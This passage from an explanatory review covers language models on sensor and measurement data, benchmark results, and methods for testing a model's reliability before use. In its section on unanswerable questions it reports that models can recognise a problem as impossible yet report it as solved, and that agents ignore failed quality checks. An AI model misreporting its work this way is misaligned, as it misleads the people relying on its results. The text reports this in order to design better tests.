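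- **A built-in calculator.** *IGC* (2025) adds a calculating module to Llama 3.1 8B. The module has to work around the model's three-digit tokens, because the place value of a token's digits depends on how long the whole number is.

The built-in calculator is a form of delegation, since the language model supplies the numbers and the module does the arithmetic. None of these fixes helps a model decide which numbers to compare.

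### Signals through a learned encoder

A model that receives a signal through an encoder doesn't have to read digits or a plot. *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (Chen, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called SLIP. Its encoder cuts each channel into short stretches and turns them into vectors. When a sensor takes readings more often, the stretches contain more readings, so one model can handle both a fast heart monitor and a slow clinical record.

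The encoder then condenses the recording into 65 vectors. One represents the whole signal, and the other 64 go to the part of a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, that writes the answer. Chen and colleagues trained SLIP on more than 600,000 captioned signals, both to match each signal with its caption and to write the caption.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned SLIP and two similar designs, OpenTSLM and SensorLM, to answer questions, then compared them. All three used the same language model. SensorLM isn't public, so the team rebuilt it and trained it on SLIP's data.

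| Questions about | OpenTSLM | SensorLM | SLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic patterns in a series | 78.1% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| Activity, from motion sensors | 63.4% | 60.8% | 64.4% |
| Sleep stages | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.2% |
| Electrocardiograms | 35.5% | 30.3% | 37.2% |

The OpenTSLM column shows the better of two versions. SLIP led on every test, but only by about a point on activity and sleep stages. It got most of the electrocardiogram questions wrong. Those questions depend on details of the waveform, such as the interval between two small waves, while captions mostly describe the overall pattern. On a separate heart-condition test, SLIP scored about two points below an encoder trained on raw signals without captions.

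Training on captions also gives the encoder little reason to preserve each reading, so this route suits questions that need only a description:

| A description is enough | Exact values are necessary |
|---|---|
| Is this person walking or sitting? | How many steps did this person take? |
| Does the vibration resemble a worn bearing? | When did the bearing first exceed 80 °C? |
| Does the count rate look steady? | By how many counts does the sample exceed the background? |

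### A specialist's notes in a general model's reasoning

A small model trained on signals may recognise a fault without being able to explain it, while a large general model may reason well but miss the fault. He, Han and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of model in *SenTSR-Bench*. Their benchmark has 110 recordings of vibration and temperature from real machines and 330 multiple-choice questions about what happened, why, and how to fix it.

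Researchers fine-tuned a specialist model with 3 billion parameters on 6,000 questions about synthetic signals. They rewarded it for correct answers in the required format, so nobody had to write example explanations. For each test question, the specialist writes an analysis. The software places this at the start of the reasoning of a general model, Claude 3.7, and adds a sentence that prompts Claude to reflect on it. Claude also receives the signal and continues reasoning from there.

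| Model | What happened | Why | How to fix it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 51.2% | 59.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude 3.7 with a plot | 76.4% | 54.2% | 55.5% | 62.0% |
| Both | 82.7% | 66.1% | 59.7% | 69.5% |

The combination improved most at identifying causes, which required both the pattern and an explanation for it. Putting the specialist's analysis in the prompt instead helped less. He et al. also found that the general model did worse when it received the analysis without the signal, which fits the earlier evidence that labels discard information.

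The combined system still got three in ten questions wrong. Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025, and a current model may gain less from the specialist because it starts from a higher score.

### Does a fluent explanation reflect the signal?

A system that explains its answers can write a convincing account of movements that never happened. In *TRACE-TS*, Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in a system that recognises activities from wearable sensors. They trained an ordinary classifier and calculated which sensor channels and moments most influenced its decisions. A large language model turned these results into explanations that linked each conclusion to particular sensor readings. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Gemma 4 4B with a signal encoder, to both name the activity and write the explanation.

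Across seven datasets, the system named the right activity 84.4% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the best specialised classifier and 66.7% for the best earlier system based on a language model. But its explanations were about as similar to the reference explanations when it was wrong as when it was right. Their BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, was 95.5 for wrong predictions and 95.6 for correct ones.

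Rastogi and colleagues then used language models as judges to compare the explanations step by step:

| Part of the explanation that matches the reference | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, such as a burst of arm movement | 30.8% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate conclusions | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Overall conclusion | 88.7% | 14.8% |

The gap in the last row is partly unavoidable, because an explanation that leads to the wrong activity will rarely reach the right overall conclusion. The first row is more informative. Even when the system identified the right activity, fewer than a third of its observations matched the reference. Some of the unmatched observations may have been valid, because several sensors can record the same movement.

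In another experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained the system with randomly shuffled evidence. Its accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, but the match between observations fell from 21.5% to 8.7%. A system can therefore learn to name the activity correctly while citing the wrong readings, so its accuracy reveals little about its explanations.

Similarity scores also barely change when citations are wrong. When the researchers replaced the sensors and links cited in the reference explanations with plausible but wrong ones, BERTScore fell by half a point, while agreement on the overall conclusion fell from 76% to 4%. But the judges still measure agreement with explanations written by another model, not with the movement itself.

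Five human experts also rated the explanations, giving averages of 4.35 out of 5 for logic and 4.15 for how well the signal supported them. An explanation could lose points for citing rhythmic arm movement that the sensors never recorded, even if the person really was walking. For measurements that matter, a user can check a cited peak or time against the data with a short program.

### Does quantitative work need a different kind of model?

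*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) argues that better training can't solve the problem, because language models learn from descriptions of the world, and descriptions leave out data. The paper proposes training Large Quantitative Models directly on an organisation's records and using a language model only to translate questions and report results.

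Their central argument is mathematical. If a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about an answer with m possible values, then for any model that has only the description

probability of error ≥ (η − 1) ÷ log₂(m − 1)

Suppose a note says only that counts "rose slightly after 14:00", and this leaves 1,024 totals equally likely. A model given only the note has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the right total. A larger model can't do better, since the total isn't in the note.

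The argument is sound, but it applies to descriptions, not to the readings themselves. If the model has all the counts in its prompt or can open the file, η is 0 and the formula rules nothing out. Vandeventer and colleagues accept this for small datasets. They reply that large records don't fit in a context window and that three problems remain even when the data do fit:

- **Reproducibility.** The same question may get a different answer tomorrow.
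- **Lineage.** Nobody can trace a number back to the records behind it.
- **Calibration.** A model's stated confidence is only more text.

Code execution addresses much of this. The program for the radioactive sample reads every count, gives the same totals each time and names the file and column it used. It can also calculate the uncertainty of 50 counts. Vandeventer and colleagues object that the model wrote the program, so the result is only as reproducible and traceable as the process that wrote it. But they count a model as reproducible even if its training involved chance, provided its developers freeze it and give it a version number. A saved program meets the same standard.

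The objection does hold for the choice of program. A model may write a different program next time, or one that mistakes the first reading for a column name. Testing and saving the program solves this for repeated questions. The proposed models would face a similar problem, because a language model would still translate each question into a query, and the AskWearables planner chose 54 days instead of 28 at that step.

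The case for separate quantitative models is stronger where no formula gives the answer. In the health tests by Li and colleagues, specialised models were far better than the best language model at classifying states such as sleep stages, even though the language model could write code. A language model could call a specialised model as a tool, and Vandeventer and colleagues say they do not object to this if the tool's results are traceable and its uncertainty is calibrated.

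They offer little evidence that their own, more ambitious design would do better. Their main example is a system for detecting intruders in a computer network, in which a specialised model makes the decisions and a language model writes the report. Its precision was 0.91, meaning 91% of its alarms were right, but they compare it with other specialised detectors, not with a language model that runs code. They also acknowledge that it isn't a full Large Quantitative Model. Wild co-wrote the study behind it, and all three authors are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company that develops systems of the kind they propose.

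## How should a model's reliability on measurement data be tested before use?

A published score describes a model's performance on another group's data, settings and tolerance, and changing any of these can move the score by tens of percentage points. A laboratory that wants to use a model on its own detector or simulator can learn more by testing the model, with the prompt, settings and tools it plans to use, on data whose answers it already knows.

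### Data with a known answer

Real measurements rarely come with a correct answer, so the tester generates them. For the physicist's question about the radioactive sample, this takes a few lines of Python:

```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
background = rng.poisson(100, 12)
sample = rng.poisson(110, 12)
```

The program draws twelve background counts with an average of 100 and twelve sample counts with an average of 110, so the physicist knows that the sample adds 10 counts per interval. A tested program then calculates the totals, the excess and its uncertainty for the answer key. Changing the 1 in the second line produces new data, so the physicist can generate unlimited problems that can't have been in any model's training data.

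To test a model on simulator output, the tester can use cases that people can solve on paper. A steel wall with a conductivity of 50 W/(m·K), 10 centimetres thick and with faces 100 K apart, conducts 50 × 100 ÷ 0.1 = 50,000 watts per square metre. The tester can enter the conductivity as 0.5 instead of 50, so that the simulator reports 500 watts per square metre, and check whether the model detects the error.

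The tester then changes one thing at a time, so that a fall in the score has one likely cause:

- Length: 24 readings, then 2,400, then a full day.
- Noise: for counts, a weaker sample that adds 3 per interval instead of 10.
- Units: one run in counts per 10 seconds and the other in counts per minute.
- Missing readings: some intervals left blank, or filled with 0 or 9999.
- Duplicated channels: a second column that repeats the first detector's counts under another name.

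Each fault inserted into the test data should change the result of a careless calculation, or a model can pass by ignoring it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this rule in *RADAR* when they inserted five kinds of fault into 53 real tables. They kept a repaired copy of each faulty table and used a program to compute the right answer from it. With code execution, OpenAI's o4-mini got every question right on the clean tables, but its performance fell by 59% on the faulty ones. A test on clean data alone would have missed this problem, though newer models may do much better.

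The answer must also be recoverable from the data. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, simulated systems such as a bouncing ball, changed at most one property during each run, and asked agents which property had changed, if any. Making the ball bouncier after its last bounce leaves no trace, so they kept a change only if its effect was more than twice the expected noise in at least one channel. They then compared the original noise with noise four times as strong:

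| Model | Original noise | Four times the noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 56% |

Guessing would score 19%. Stronger noise makes the task harder for any method, so a tester should run a conventional program on the same data, as in the radio benchmark, to find out how many of the points the model lost were attainable.

Bendinelli and colleagues also had the agents write reusable programs. At the original noise level, GPT-5.5's programs got 85% right on the recordings it had worked with but 67% on new ones. A laboratory that plans to save a model's program should therefore test it on data the model has never received.

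### Questions that have no answer

Some questions should have "cannot be determined" as the correct answer. The easiest way to write one is to take a question that has an answer and delete information needed to reach it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) did this with language puzzles, removing a single example from each. A physicist could delete the background run from the data and ask how many counts the sample adds. The test should include both the complete and incomplete versions, because otherwise a model that always refuses to answer would score well.

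*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of industrial quality-control tasks, one in which a check passes and one in which it fails. For example, before comparing parts, an agent has to check that the measuring device is precise enough. If it isn't, the agent should stop or change its plan. Thirteen models took the right step 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% when it failed.

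The 19% comes from a strict rule that counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Human experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the agent acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the check failed, with a plausible range of 31% to 61%.

Telling the models that they could stop helped some of them in some cases and hurt them in others. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 23% to 79% when the right step was to stop or change plan, but fell from 82% to 67% when it was to continue. The wording of the prompt can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, so the test should use the same prompt as the real work. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models can notice in their reasoning that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved, so the tester should score the final report.

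Finally, the tester should ask the questions without any data. If the model still beats guessing, the questions give away their answers, perhaps because "yes" is right too often. *QuAnTS* (2025), a benchmark paper on human movement, reports this check and the reverse, in which a model gets the series without the question. Offering answer options also inflates scores, so numerical questions should ask for the number.

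### Finding the job that failed

To find out which of the four jobs the model got wrong, the tester can repeat the question and supply one more correct piece each time:

| What the model receives | What it still has to do | If the answer is now right, the likely fault was in |
|---|---|---|
| The file and the question | Everything | – |
| Also the 24 counts as text, correctly labelled | Choose, calculate, judge | Reading the file |
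| Also the method: compare the totals and divide the difference by √(1st total + 2nd total) | Calculate, judge | Choosing the calculation |
| Also the results: 1,200, 1,320 and 2.4 standard deviations | Judge | Calculating |

If the model still calls the sample proven radioactive after the last step, it has misjudged the result. Each step should keep the pieces added earlier, because a model may fail at two jobs, and fixing only one wouldn't change the answer. A second attempt can succeed by luck, so the tester should run each version several times and include plain retries for comparison.

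*What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) used this approach on questions about sets of images. Verified information about the particular images raised accuracy by an average of 54.6 percentage points across three models, while another kind of help left it about six points lower than no help. The approach can therefore show clearly which part of a task a model needs help with.

A model's ability to copy data accurately should be tested separately from its ability to interpret the data. In *ABRA* (2026), a test with medical scans, agents received the correct outline of an abnormality and only had to enter it in the viewing software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this correctly in all 44 tasks.

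Testers can also use an agent's saved programs and outputs to locate a fault without new runs. Peng and colleagues examined 548 wrong decisions after failed checks. In 201 of them, the agent had computed and reported the check correctly and then ignored the result. In another 111, it had computed a wrong value, so better arithmetic would help with these but not with the 201.

### Setting the tolerance

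A model's answer can differ from the answer key because the model made a mistake, rounded, or made a different but reasonable choice. A good tolerance allows for rounding and reasonable choices but not mistakes. Many benchmarks allow a 5% difference, which *ChartAgent* (2025) describes as the standard for questions about charts.

A 5% tolerance is far too loose for the simulated metal part. The estimated peak temperature was 1,145.0 K, and the metal becomes too weak above 1,130 K. At 5%, any answer within 57 K of the estimate would pass, including the 1,123.7 K from the coarsest grid, which makes the part look safe. The finest grid's result was 1.3 K from the estimate, so a tolerance of 2 K would be reasonable.

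For the radioactive sample, a 5% tolerance can be far too strict. If the answer key is the 10 counts per interval that the physicist built into the data, the 5% rule accepts 9.5 to 10.5. But the uncertainty of the excess is 50.2 counts over twelve intervals, or 4.2 per interval, so a flawless analysis would land in that range less than one time in ten. Accepting anything within two uncertainties, from 1.6 to 18.4, would pass about 95% of flawless analyses, but also many poor ones. A better test compares the model's answer with what a tested program gets from the same 24 readings. The same random scatter then affects both answers, so the tolerance only has to cover rounding.

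The inputs' precision gives a more general way to set the limit. The developers of *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of radiotherapy calculations, randomly changed each decimal input by up to 0.05% and measured how far the correct answer moved. This gave a tolerance of 1% for most quantities, 0.5% for calibrating a radiation beam and 2% for radioactive decay. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* turns the same idea into a formula:

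tolerance = the larger of 1% and 0.1% × κ

Here κ is the percentage by which the answer changes when the most influential input changes by 1%. Raising the sample's total by 1%, or 13.2 counts, raises the excess of 120 counts by 11%, so κ is 11 and the tolerance is 1.1%. A quantity that can be close to zero, such as the drift of a stable sensor, needs a fixed margin instead, because a percentage tolerance would also be close to zero.

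A test can also base its margin of error on how much the answer varies between reasonable ways of analyzing the data. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, accepts any cell count within 50 of 1,374,915, since applying the same filters in a different order can change the count slightly. A 5% tolerance would accept an error of almost 69,000 cells.

Even with a carefully chosen tolerance, a test can accept answers produced by a wrong method. In one kind of beam calibration, *MedPhysBench* never detected when an answer left out either of two small correction factors, because the resulting errors were smaller than the tolerance. Asking for the intermediate figures as well would reveal the omission.

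Scores can depend heavily on the tolerance. In *QCBench* (2025), a chemistry benchmark, the best models scored above 42% at the strictest setting and above 80% at the most lenient. It therefore helps to record the size of each error as well as whether the answer passed. In *WirelessBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 68% with a tolerance and 52% when answers had to be within 0.1%, so 16 points came from near misses. Errors in units or magnitude are far more dangerous and should fail under any sensible tolerance. The scoring program should convert units before it compares answers, as Ran and colleagues did.

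### Right once, on average or every time

A model can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that published scores too often rest on a single run. With five runs per question, a tester can report three different scores:

- the average share of correct attempts, which benchmarks call pass@1
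- the share of questions that the model got right at least once, or pass@5
- the share that it got right all five times, or pass^5

If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each of five independent attempts, it has a 99.999% chance of being right at least once but only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being right all five times.

AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, uses five runs. Its 80 questions require calculations from real spreadsheets and documents, and the agents can run Python. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the headline score is the share of questions answered correctly on all five attempts, although the firm's other benchmarks mostly report the average. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* had a different leader on each measure in early December 2026:

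| Measure | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right all five times (headline) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.5% |
| Right on average | Inkling 2 Small | 71.3% |
| Right at least once | Inkling 2 Mini | 91.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%) right every time. Its chance of getting a single answer right is higher than that, but someone who chose a model by the 91.3% figure would still have to recheck its answers.

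The launch results in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) show that errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-5.5 was right on 66% of attempts and got 50% of questions right all five times. If it had the same chance on every question, it would have got only about 13% (0.66⁵) right all five times, so it must have got some questions right nearly always and others wrong nearly always. Rerunning a question and taking the most common answer won't help when the model consistently gets it wrong, because all five answers can match and still be wrong. In 57% of the failed attempts that Artificial Analysis classified, the model had settled early on a wrong interpretation.

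The share of tasks a model solves on every run also falls as the number of runs rises. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of them at least once but 17.6% in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share solved in all 20 runs, at 47.5%.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a model answers 300 independent test questions without an error. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and the 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

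(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A test of 300 trials without an error can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1%. At 50 reports a day, that rate would mean one wrong report every two days. When a test finds no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. In *ABRA*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 44 copies without an error, which can't rule out an error rate of up to 6.6%.

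The calculation assumes independent trials. Thirty questions with ten runs each make 300 answers, but if a model always gives the same answer to the same question, the test contains only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* treats all 20 runs of a task as one unit when it estimates uncertainty. A laboratory should devote most of its testing to new data and repeat a smaller set of questions to measure consistency.

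### Can a model write the test?

Writing good questions takes experts' time. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses language models for most of the writing. A user supplies a dataset and a description of what the test should cover. One model suggests topics, and another writes question templates. Each template is a Python function that selects recordings and computes the correct option, so it can produce many questions.

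Every template has to pass three checks. First, the code must run. Second, a language model must judge the question relevant, unambiguous and impossible to answer without the data. Third, a stronger and a weaker model take the test, and the system rejects the template if the weaker model scores higher. A successful template costs about $0.09.

Gwiazda and colleagues generated 857 questions from heart recordings, hospital monitors, share prices and weather data. GPT-5 did best, averaging 51.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models received plots and couldn't run code, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would do.

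The checks have gaps. Only 71.5% of the templates passed the first time. The weaker model beat the stronger one in 17.8% of cases, although each comparison used only three questions, so some of these reversals were probably due to chance. The model that reviews the questions doesn't check whether the answers are right. One template asks whether a share price shows strong momentum, but the generating model chose the weights and cut-offs in the formula that decides the answer, so a test-taker could reasonably disagree. Cardiologists also objected to some of the terms in the heart questions. A laboratory that uses such a tool should have an expert check every template, because a mistake in a template affects every question it produces.

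### What synthetic data leave out

Generated data contain only the faults someone thought to include. The physicist's program draws independent counts from a steady source, but a real detector may drift as the room warms up or pick up interference when a nearby motor starts. Bendinelli and colleagues used simulations with regular readings, no gaps and at most one sudden change, and they write that their results are evidence of reasoning under controlled conditions, not of readiness for complex industrial use.

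A good result on synthetic data justifies a trial on real data. The physicist can measure a calibration source of known activity, or reuse old runs that two people have analysed independently. Inserting faults into real tables, as Gu and colleagues did, is a useful compromise between synthetic and real data, since the rest of the data stays realistic. Before relying on the model, the laboratory can run it alongside the existing method for a few weeks and investigate every disagreement. It should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the instrument changes.

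Each part of the test points to a different restriction if the model fails it:

| Test condition | What it detects | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Longer series | Skipped or repeated readings | Let a program read the file |
| Weaker signal or more noise | Scatter reported as a trend | Fix the threshold for a real effect in advance |
| Mixed units | Missed conversions | Convert units in fixed software first |
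| Missing or placeholder readings | Gaps treated as real values | Have software flag gaps and stop |
| Duplicated channels | The same reading counted twice | Remove duplicates before the analysis |
| Questions without an answer | Conclusions that the data can't support | Have a person approve every conclusion |
| Correct method supplied | A poor choice of calculation | Let the model run only agreed calculations |
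| Repeated runs | Answers that change from run to run | Save one tested program and reuse it |
| Real cases with known results | Faults that the generator left out | Use the model only alongside the existing method |
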